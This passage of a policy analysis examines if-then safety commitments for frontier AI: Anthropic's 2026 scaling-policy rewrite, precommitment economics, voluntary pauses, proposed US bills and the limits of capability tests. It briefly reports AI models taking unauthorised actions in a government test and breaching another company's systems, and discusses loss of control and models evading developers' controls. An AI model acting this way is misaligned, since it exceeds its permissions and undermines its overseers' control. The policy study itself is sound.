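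Even if the effort was that large, it might not have produced stronger rules if directed elsewhere. Habryka cites two signs of support for more direct regulation: proposals for a moratorium on new data centres, and SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have exposed developers to liability for catastrophic harm. But SB 1047 is an awkward example of a rival approach, because it would also have required developers to write and follow safety protocols much like the companies' own frameworks. The state's governor vetoed it in 2024. Karnofsky replies that attempts to slow AI directly have made almost no progress, while California's SB 53 and the EU's code now include testing and safety frameworks.

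Campos predicted in 2023 that companies would promote a weak version of these policies and that lawmakers would adopt it, because outsiders have trouble judging the details that separate a weak version from a strong one. That has largely happened in the United States, where SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June 2026 that a draft federal bill would adopt a similar transparency framework, but still considered it the best AI safety bill so far.

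Hubinger's prediction has done worse. In 2026, he wrote that scaling policies were now extremely unlikely to turn into the regulation he had hoped for, and that people should put less weight on that strategy. The weak rules have not yet led to strong ones, but this doesn't show that they prevented strong ones. More likely, there was too little political will for any rule that would slow the leading companies much.

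### Rules that remove the permission

A regulator could remove the permission by requiring evidence of safety before each increase in scale, whether or not the model had reached a trigger. A developer that couldn't explain why its next model would be safe would have to wait. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as with nuclear reactors, and it wouldn't depend on anyone guessing the right capability to test for.

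The burden depends on how much evidence the regulator demands. Karnofsky gives the example of a developer that has to rule out that someone will steal its model and that later techniques will make the stolen copy catastrophically dangerous. He thinks nobody knows how to do this, so the requirement would amount to an immediate pause and face the same political opposition. A lower standard of evidence is compatible with an if-then commitment, but someone still has to decide what counts as enough. The demand for evidence can also be circular, because researchers may need to build a more capable model to learn whether it is safe.

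An alternative is to set an explicit limit on total risk. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compares Anthropic's first policy with guidance from the British government, recommends that companies define verifiable risk thresholds. Campos wanted each threshold to state a probability and a severity, such as a 1 percent chance of killing more than 1 percent of people. He proposed that an independent body choose a panel of forecasters and experts in risk management and AI. The panel would estimate, for example, the annual chance that a particular state would steal an ASL-3 model, and the chance of a catastrophe before the tests for the next tier triggered.

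A limit on the combined risk from all developers would deal with the accumulation of small risks. Suppose a regulator accepted a total risk of 1 in 1,000 a year and divided it equally among twenty models. Each model would be allowed a risk of about 1 in 20,000 a year, and that allowance would shrink whenever another company entered the market. No existing test could reliably distinguish such a model from one ten times as dangerous. The regulator would also have to decide how to divide the total among competitors, each of which would have reasons to underestimate its own risk.

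Campos points out that nuclear engineers also had to estimate the chance of accidents that had rarely or never happened, and that they got better with practice. But they could work from the known failure rates of pumps and valves, and no one can yet break down an AI model's behaviour into parts with known failure rates. Rough estimates would still help people compare models and notice disagreements that words like "unlikely" conceal. Publishing a limit would also require a company or government to state what chance of mass death it would accept.

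## The case for discretion over precommitment, and the reply

Limits on risk and capability triggers are both forms of precommitment, in which a developer fixes a decision before it knows all the relevant facts. Some people who care about AI safety now think this is a mistake, including Karnofsky, who helped design if-then commitments. They prefer discretion, in which the developer decides what to do about a dangerous model after learning more about the model and the circumstances. The argument for precommitment is older than the AI industry and comes mostly from economics.

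### Why anyone would tie their own hands

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the classic argument in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They described time inconsistency, in which a plan that is best when announced can stop being best when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened. One of their examples is a flood plain. A government doesn't want people to build houses there, so it would like them to believe that it will never pay for flood defences. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the sensible choice. People foresee this and build, and the government ends up paying for dams. Despite its good intentions, the government gets a worse result, only because it remained free to decide later whether to pay.

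A promise to pause AI development has a similar structure. Much of the benefit comes early, when researchers join the company because of the promise, critics soften and competitors write similar policies. By the time a model meets the trigger, the company already has those benefits, and pausing would mostly hurt it. Even a company that made the promise sincerely would then have reasons to keep developing.

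But the people who write a rule in advance know less than those who decide later. In a simple model, the right length of a delay is x, which nobody knows yet, and a delay of length d causes harm of (d − x)². A developer with discretion will learn x before choosing, but prefers a delay that is shorter by b, so it chooses x − b and the harm is always b². The best fixed rule sets the delay at the average of x, and its expected harm is the variance of x. An if-then rule ties the delay to a signal, such as a test result, so at best its expected harm is the variance that remains once the signal is known. The if-then rule beats discretion only when that variance is smaller than b².

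Suppose a new model's safeguards need between 10 and 34 weeks of work, with every length equally likely. The variance is 24²/12, or 48. A perfect test of whether the work will take more than 22 weeks halves the range, which reduces the variance to 12²/12, or 12. If the test is wrong 10 percent of the time, the errors add 0.1 × 0.9 × 12², or about 13, to the variance.

| Way of deciding | Expected harm |
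|---|---|
| 22-week delay for every model | 48 |
| If-then rule, test always right | 12 |
| If-then rule, test wrong 10% of the time | 25 |
| If-then rule, test wrong 20% of the time | 35 |
| Discretion, developer stops 3 weeks early | 9 |
| Discretion, developer stops 5 weeks early | 25 |
| Discretion, developer stops 8 weeks early | 64 |

A developer that would stop only 3 weeks early should be free to decide, even if the test is perfect. One that would stop 8 weeks early is so biased that imposing the same delay on every model is better than letting it decide. At 5 weeks, a commitment tied to the test is better than discretion only if the test is wrong less than about one time in ten.

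The model treats a delay that is a week too long as just as bad as one that is a week too short. Anyone who fears a catastrophe would consider the short delay worse, and would therefore judge discretion more harshly, since the biased developer always errs on the short side. The model also assumes that the developer learns x exactly. If the developer sees the test result but remains uncertain about x, with a variance of v, the expected loss from discretion is v + b². The if-then rule then does better if its remaining variance exceeds v by less than b². So discretion is preferable only if the developer knows something useful that nobody could have written into the rule. An unclear test is not enough, because the developer may be just as unsure what it means.

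### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic moved a long way towards discretion with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version dropped the description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's comparison of the versions lists several other losses. Anthropic now specifies safeguards only for the next capability level, where it used to cover two. It no longer promises to make an "affirmative case" that it has dealt with the risks once a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It also turned protection of model weights against theft by states into a recommendation for the whole industry.

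Anthropic promises to maintain at least its existing ASL-3 protections for models that meet its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Beyond that, as GovAI points out, Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards that its escape clause allowed it to weaken, but now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if its competitors do so or if it has a clear lead.

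Anthropic replaced the old commitments with three things, including recommendations for the industry and a roadmap of its own goals. The recommendations match capabilities to the safeguards it thinks would manage the risks if every developer adopted them, so the if-then structure survives as advice. Anthropic calls the roadmap's goals nonbinding but promises to grade its progress on them in public. One goal is to find a way of attacking its own systems that outperforms the hundreds of outsiders it pays to report flaws through its bug bounty programme. Another is to keep central records of its critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of misconduct by staff or AI models.

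The third replacement is a risk report every three to six months that explains how the models' capabilities, the possible threats and the safeguards fit together, and estimates the overall risk. The reports also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if it thinks they add significant risk. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must approve the report if the company decides to proceed partly because its competitors' models already pose similar risks.

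Anthropic gave three reasons for the redesign. Its tests had left it too unsure of the risk to persuade other companies or governments to act. Governments had come to care more about competitiveness and growth. And a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible". It could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but thought that would undermine the purpose of the policy.

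### Ambitious but achievable goals

Karnofsky led the redesign and had been pushing for it since February 2025. The old policy required whatever would make the risk low. He now thinks a company should set ambitious but achievable goals that are likely to be good for safety however events turn out. He compares this to a runner who gets a faster time by trying to beat a personal record than by trying to beat the world record.

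His evidence comes from Anthropic's experience under the old policy. The best result was on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The ASL-3 standard required strong protection against jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Largely because of this requirement, Anthropic's researchers gave priority to classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. People across the company also had to fit the classifiers into live products, keep them fast and cheap, deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, decide who could have an exemption, and get partners that offered the model on other platforms to run them too.

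Many of these people were busy with other things and had their own views about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have got as far without something very like its policy, which made it clear to everyone that this was the company's goal. He is less sure that the goal was worth the effort.

The results on security were mixed. The policy led Anthropic to expand its security work, focusing heavily on limiting how fast data can leave its systems, so that a thief would struggle to copy something as large as a model's weights. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew effort away from many duller improvements. Employees also disagreed about what the standard required. Some believed it required protection against sophisticated colleagues with authorised access to the weights, which he thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others believed it didn't,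 in which case Anthropic probably met the standard even without the new limits.

Planning for the higher levels stalled. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would cross thresholds that seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection so quickly without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect was similar. The company could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or it could make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon. He also felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models fell short of the thresholds.

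This is the testimony of one insider who designed the replacement, and there is no similar company without such a policy to compare Anthropic with. Even if it is accurate, it is better evidence for setting achievable goals than for making goals nonbinding. The work on jailbreaks succeeded under a policy that required holding back models if the safeguards weren't ready. The same requirement applied to the higher levels, where the work stalled, so it was clearly not enough there, but it may have helped where the goal was within reach.

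Karnofsky doubts that it helped much. He thinks most of the pressure came from the leadership having publicly declared a goal, and that the prospect of embarrassment and bad performance reviews is still a strong incentive. He accepts that this is an open question. Anthropic's progress on its roadmap will be useful evidence, since the company doesn't have to stop anything if it misses a goal.

He argues separately against promising to pause. He thinks a unilateral pause could one day be right, and has a private document on the circumstances that would call for one. But he has very little confidence that anyone could write those circumstances into a rule, because they depend on politics and on what evidence would convince other people. In the conditions of early 2026, he expected a lone pause to make Anthropic look deluded and to help its competitors raise money and recruit staff.

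A company that decides later will know things about politics that no capability test measures. This is a better argument for discretion than the ambiguity of the tests, but outsiders will find it hard to tell a sound political judgement from an excuse.

### Whether the promise ever bound anyone

Most of Anthropic's critics did not argue that it should have kept the old policy. Habryka thought the policy was obviously unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He wants Anthropic to stop scaling, but thought that stopping only because of the policy would make the company look as if it had sabotaged itself and now wanted to hold others back. He objected that Anthropic had made a promise, benefited from it and then broken it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a similar view in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thanked the company for admitting the change before it had to,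 but concluded that its statements about the future were now only statements of intent.

There is good evidence that Anthropic made a promise, since its first policy included an explicit commitment to pause. When a critic complained that the policy left the conditions for a pause unclear, Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. After version 3.0, he said he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, considers the new version an improvement. But he conceded that many employees had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they proved to be, and he counted himself among those who had acted poorly.

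Other people had also relied on the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used it to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to harder regulation. This resembles the flood plain problem, except that here the people who believed the announcement lost out. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment. He disputed the point about regulation because he thought the voluntary policies were meant to make if-then rules easier to put into law by showing that they worked.

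Some critics go further and say that a commitment never bound anyone if its author could revise it at will. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could not revise its policy at will, since the change took a year of hard work. He is right that the old policy had some force, but a developer keeps such a commitment only when complying is less bad for it than breaking the promise. In the model above, suppose a test result triggers a delay of 28 weeks, and the embarrassment of breaking the promise is equivalent to a loss of 50. A developer that would rather wait 22 weeks loses 6², or 36, by complying, so it keeps the promise. If it would rather wait 19 weeks, it loses 9², or 81, by complying, so it breaks the promise.

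When embarrassment is the only penalty for breaking a promise, a company will keep it if the temptation to break it is modest but not if it is large. Anthropic's record fits this well. The company put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at what it considered a reasonable cost, but dropped the pledge before reaching higher levels that might have stopped its work for years.

Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening a commitment. Mowshowitz replies that people's anger about broken commitments was what enforced them. Mowshowitz has the stronger argument, because a company that can loosen a promise without consequences whenever it sees good reason to has kept its discretion. Karnofsky does want loosening a commitment to be somewhat difficult, though less difficult than it was for him, so the two disagree about how difficult it should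 be.

They also disagree about whether to call Anthropic's remaining promises commitments. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that the company was "committed to doing as well or better" than its competitors if those competitors were all transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should now say "intending" instead. Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on public risk reports, but worried that without thresholds that trigger a response, the danger could rise slowly without ever setting off an alarm.

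GovAI's analysts, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, reacted rather negatively at first but became more positive as they studied the change. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the pledge and pause, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly and add other measures. They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. But they noted that a report of unacceptable risk would cause less alarm than a pause, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. They also feared that other companies would weaken their commitments without becoming more transparent.

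Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have bound itself to less demanding commitments, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for every model above a certain capability. This points to a fourth option missing from their list of three, which is to keep promises binding but limit them to what the company can do. The failure of the higher levels was a good reason to promise less, but a weaker reason to make so many of the new goals optional.

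### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped the pledge, Amodei announced that the company had nonetheless delayed its next model by at least six weeks. Press accounts differ on what it had delayed. Nolan's (2026) headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, refers to a release, while Johnson's report described a delay to the latest model to strengthen safeguards against hacking.

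According to the passage of Amodei's essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text, so there was no finished model to release. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

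He also disclosed some separate restrictions. As Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and had limited internal use of one model pending more tests. It was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, after moving dozens in the previous months. But it had not paused smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up some, though far from all, of the lost time.

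This case is encouraging for supporters of discretion because a company acted before anything went wrong, with no pledge forcing it to. The previous summer's pauses came in response to incidents. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one involving a model's unauthorised actions during a British government test. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models breached another company's systems.

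It is less clear that the November pause hurt Anthropic much. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. This does not suggest that investors expected a heavy loss, although rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had also circulated that weekend.

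Under StanislavKrym's post, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking such a public pause would invite a whistleblower. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. A six-week delay to one stage of training, with research continuing, doesn't seem to meet that condition.

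Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use the model for research on making later models more capable. This is a new precommitment, though the company calls it an experiment. Lifland expects it to matter more than the pretraining delay if Anthropic keeps to it throughout a period of rapid progress. It could then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scornful. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

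A freely chosen pause shows that a company will sometimes accept a delay, but not how biased its judgement is. In the model, outsiders see the chosen delay, x − b, but not x. Six weeks could be all the time the safeguards needed, or a small part of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself and sometimes doesn't. Clear conditions for resuming would help outsiders judge. In the summer, teams that Anthropic had moved to security work had to meet criteria before returning to their old jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The November delay will last longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January, so its length depends on the company's judgement.

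The pause was also only partly a departure from if-then commitments. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation of models than it had at the time, and had therefore waited. Like an if-then commitment, this decision attached a safeguard and a delay to a condition, but the company set the condition shortly before it applied, when it knew what was achievable. For the whole industry, Amodei wants legislation, including the power to block models that reach capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

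Anthropic has shown some interest in shared limits too. In February, Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a given milestone. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss figures. He was eager to work on shared measures but warned that a limit based on loss alone would have drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not reflect the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

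## The case for triggers that bind every developer

Kaplan's objection to unilateral commitments leaves open whether a pause would work if every company had to observe it. Many supporters of if-then commitments think it would. They believe the design is sound and the problem is that any company can drop out. In September 2026, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and allies as varied as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate asking for binding government standards. They complained that voluntary measures "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

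### Two developers and one pause

Suppose that developers A and B each have a model that meets a trigger, neither has the required safeguards, and each can pause or continue. Every model that goes ahead without safeguards costs each developer an expected $3 billion, from its share of any disaster and the backlash that would follow. A developer that continues alone also takes $5 billion of business from the one that pauses. Both figures are invented. The table shows each developer's gain or loss in billions of dollars, first if B shares A's worries and then if it doesn't.

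| | A | B, if worried | B, if unworried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A pauses | −8 | +2 | +6 |
| Only B pauses | +2 | −8 | −4 |
| Both continue | −6 | −6 | +2 |

If both are worried, each does $2 billion better by continuing, whatever the other does. They are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both continue and lose $6 billion each, although both would prefer a joint pause. The dilemma arises when the business that a lone developer takes from its rival (g) is larger than the expected harm that each model does to each developer (h), and h is above zero. If h were larger than g, each company would pause without any agreement.

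The unworried B thinks A's fears are mistaken and that each model brings both companies a net benefit of $1 billion. It prefers a race to a joint pause, so it would reject an offer from A to stop if B stops. Karnofsky has argued that a rival may welcome the other company's pause, and this is the case where he is right. Anthropic adds that a careful company that falls behind loses its ability to do useful safety research, which would make a lone pause even worse.

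A binding rule can work in both cases if the penalty is large enough. A penalty of more than $2 billion would make pausing the better choice for a worried developer, while an unworried one would need a penalty of more than $6 billion. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would change neither decision. The power to block a model is more reliable than a fine, because the regulator doesn't have to guess how much a developer would gain by breaking the rule.

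Companies may be able to change these payoffs themselves. Amodei says many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, he says, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". But a pause would hurt a company far more than most such practices do. Amodei also says the method works best for the leading company, and Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's effort to lead encourages everyone else to race.

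### The escape clause

Developers could address this problem voluntarily with an escape clause, which METR's 2023 proposal already allowed for. A developer with such a clause pauses only while its rival does, so it risks losing $6 billion instead of $8 billion. Two worried developers could sustain a joint pause this way if each could see what the other was doing. But an unworried rival would not pause, and the clause would then let the first developer resume too.

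The clause in Anthropic's first policy was very narrow. According to GovAI's comparison, the company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, where AI would help with the defence. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would probably not have qualified. The second version, from October 2024, required only that another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards in response, it would also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

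Anthropic never invoked either version. It had its ASL-3 safeguards ready when it needed them, and it dropped the pledge to pause before declaring that any model required the next tier. Williams and Freund think the wider clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little to the existing risk, even when they added a lot. In a close race, some competitor is nearly always about to pass the threshold, so the clause could have applied most of the time. Anthropic would also have had to judge its competitors' safeguards from the outside.

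### What the binding proposals would require

Williams and Freund also argued that if the core problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. In early 2026, they thought it was doing less than its own reasoning implied it should. The table shows what several proposals would do, starting with the Seoul commitments, which are voluntary but come closest to an industry-wide promise.

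| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Risk above a threshold that the company sets | The company | It does not develop or deploy the model |
| Bengio and co-authors in *Science* (2024) | Dangerous capabilities | Governments, with companies acting first | Safeguards, or a halt until they are ready |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2024) | AI too close to escaping human control | Public AI safety institutes | States halt potentially unsafe training |
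| Amodei's principles (2026) | Capability thresholds, not yet specified | The US government | It blocks models whose safety has not kept up |
| SAFE AI Act (2026 draft) | A model that fails government standards or seems too dangerous | The Commerce Department | It can block the release |
| MONITOR Act (2026) | The planned release of any advanced model | A regulator in the Commerce Department | No release without approval |
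| FRONTIER Act (2026 revision) | A model judged dangerous | A regulator in the Commerce Department | The government can block the model |

The Seoul commitments have an unusually wide reach. The original sixteen signatories included companies from the United States, China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. But the commitments carry no penalty for breaking them, and several signatories never published the framework they had promised. A worried company could have taken the commitments as a sign that others would stop too, but it had little reason to rely on that.

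Bengio and his co-authors regarded company commitments as a stopgap until regulation was in place. They wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models, and to halt that development in response to worrying capabilities. They also suggested laws with triggers, so that strict requirements would take effect automatically if AI reached certain milestones and relax if progress slowed.

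The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would need at least the United States and China to join. It leaves the hardest question to the safety institutes, which would have to decide how close to losing control is too close. Developers of general-purpose models could continue if they showed a regulator that the chance of losing control was below, say, 0.002 percent a year, or 1 in 50,000. No existing test could show that. According to the proposal, the signatories would check on one another out of self-interest, but it doesn't explain how.

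Amodei's principles come closest to turning Anthropic's old policy into law. They include the power to block models that pass thresholds without matching safeguards, as well as duties that would apply to every frontier model. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training such a model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would also test the models. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block any release, training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk, through a defined process that prevents "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable, given how little anyone knows about assessing these risks.

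Six weeks earlier, a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress had leaked, and it set a much higher bar for blocking models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could have stopped a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. This trigger comes very late, because a model that could coach a novice through making a weapon might not qualify until someone was about to use it that way. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill could make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were.

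OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a proposal on the same day as Amodei. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they called, like Pachocki the week before, for shared limits that a developer could pass only with sufficient safeguards. Their limits would apply to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They do say that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", which illustrates the collective-action problem.

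The bills before Congress in December 2026 are more specific about who decides than about what the triggers are. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing agency, could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations for testing. The FRONTIER Act provides a way to block a dangerous model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards, so it doesn't define in advance what would make a model dangerous.

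The MONITOR Act isn't strictly an if-then commitment, because an advanced model would need approval regardless of its test results. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as with a nuclear reactor. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

### Laws that leave the trigger to the developer

Existing laws are less ambitious. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a consensus is emerging on regulation through published safety frameworks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces this partly to the controversy over SB 1047, after which state lawmakers emphasized transparency more and liability less. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 both require large developers to write and publish their own protocols.

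All three of these laws leave the thresholds to the developer, and none names a capability at which particular safeguards become compulsory. California's does specify that it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

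If companies write their own triggers, the law solves only part of the collective-action problem. It discourages companies from dropping a commitment, but a company that wants to keep developing can set its threshold high from the start. In the example, an unworried B could comply with the law and never pause.

The policy outline *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would close this gap. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as they already do for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle pathogens. They would publish the levels within six months, and independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards. California may take a similar approach. Recommendations that the state released in November 2026 call for baseline standards set by the state, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI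 Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

### Developers in other countries

An American law can't stop a Chinese company from training a model. It could set conditions for selling access in the United States, as the EU does for models on the European market, but anyone can still download weights a foreign company has published. The American lead over China is also far shorter than the many years of slowdown Lifland wants, so he expects international coordination to be necessary.

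The best reply is that Chinese developers depend partly on American ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. If the American lead is six months, and Chinese developers would progress at half their present speed without American models to copy, a complete American pause could last about a year before they caught up. If they lost only a tenth of their speed, they would catch up in less than seven months. So this reply supports waiting for safeguards that take months to build, but not for ones that take many years.

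Amodei's answer is to maintain export controls while seeking cooperation with China. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but far short of letting each side inspect the other's data centres. A treaty with a trigger has a further weakness. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that a promise to stop once things become dangerous is hard to believe, and that there may be too little time to coordinate by then. By contrast, a company that slows down now shows it is serious. States could partly address these problems by starting inspections when they sign the treaty, long before any model meets the trigger.

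### Capture by the companies

A binding rule may also serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Westover criticises a system in which a company must halt unless it can convince outside auditors that its model is safe. Nobody knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to approve. He expects companies to "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Vague standards would also leave room for favouritism.

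Anthropic's leaked bill shows that the worry is reasonable. Besides setting the trigger late, it would have let companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. A company that can choose its evaluator can still favour a lenient one.

But a company that writes, applies and judges its own policy already has all the influence that a captured regulator would give it. The danger a law adds is official approval, which could reassure the public and protect the company in court. Amodei does not want compliance with the law to shield companies from liability, and he wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. None of the three bills in Congress would override stronger state laws.

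Having the government run the tests would also help. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on another proposal, suggests that with only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. It also warns that a government gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". An understaffed agency could delay every release or approve most of them with little scrutiny, and companies would press it to approve them.

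### Triggers frozen in law

Anthropic has rewritten its policy many times as it learned what its tests could measure. Congress could not amend a statute nearly as often, so even small choices of wording might last for years. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws count only deaths, injuries or damage from a "single incident", while a federal draft has no such limit. A model that helped hundreds of people carry out separate small attacks might therefore create a catastrophic risk under the federal draft but not under California's law.

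The usual solution is for the legislature to write the procedure and penalties into law, and for an agency to set and update the thresholds. The SAFE AI Act and the proposal for hazard levels both work roughly like this. This brings back some discretion, but it belongs to the agency instead of the company, and the agency doesn't lose business when a model is late. The agency could still commit itself by publishing each threshold well before any model was likely to reach it, and by publicly explaining any change.

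Leaving the trigger undefined is a poor alternative. Bureau of AI objects that the new proposals for emergency shutdowns assume someone will recognise an imminent catastrophe, but don't specify what evidence would be enough. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt almost as soon as it became law, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. For much of that time, the Secretary would probably lack the standards that the law is supposed to provide for deciding whether to stop a model.

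## Whether dangerous capability can be measured well enough to act on

Whether a company or a government sets the trigger, an if-then commitment assumes that someone can judge from test results when a model has met it. For biological weapons, this assumption has held only partly. For a time, tests could show that models were not dangerous, but no test has yet shown convincingly that a model is dangerous.

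### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability or that it lacks it. If a commitment requires safeguards only for models with the capability, it needs a test that can show the capability is present. If it requires safeguards unless the developer can show that the capability is absent, a test that can show absence is enough. A company that wants to persuade its competitors or a government to act will usually have to show that the capability is present.

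Most tests are much better at one of these than the other. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that developers give them all an easy test of biological knowledge. Dangerous models reach the alarm score 95 percent of the time, and safe ones 60 percent of the time.

| Test result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
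| Below the alarm score | 1 | 32 | 3% |
| At or above the alarm score | 19 | 48 | 28% |

A low score is strong evidence of safety because it cuts the odds of danger to an eighth, whereas a high score multiplies them by only about 1.6. A developer whose model reaches the alarm score is therefore in a grey zone, where it has lost its case that the risk is low but gained only weak evidence that the risk is high.

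The test becomes less useful as models improve. Once 95 percent of safe models reach the alarm score, as dangerous models do, a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous whatever its result, the same as before testing. For a high score to be strong evidence of danger, developers need a test that safe models rarely trigger. If only 5 percent of safe models reached the alarm score, a model that reached it would have an 83 percent chance of being dangerous.

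### The precaution of May 2025

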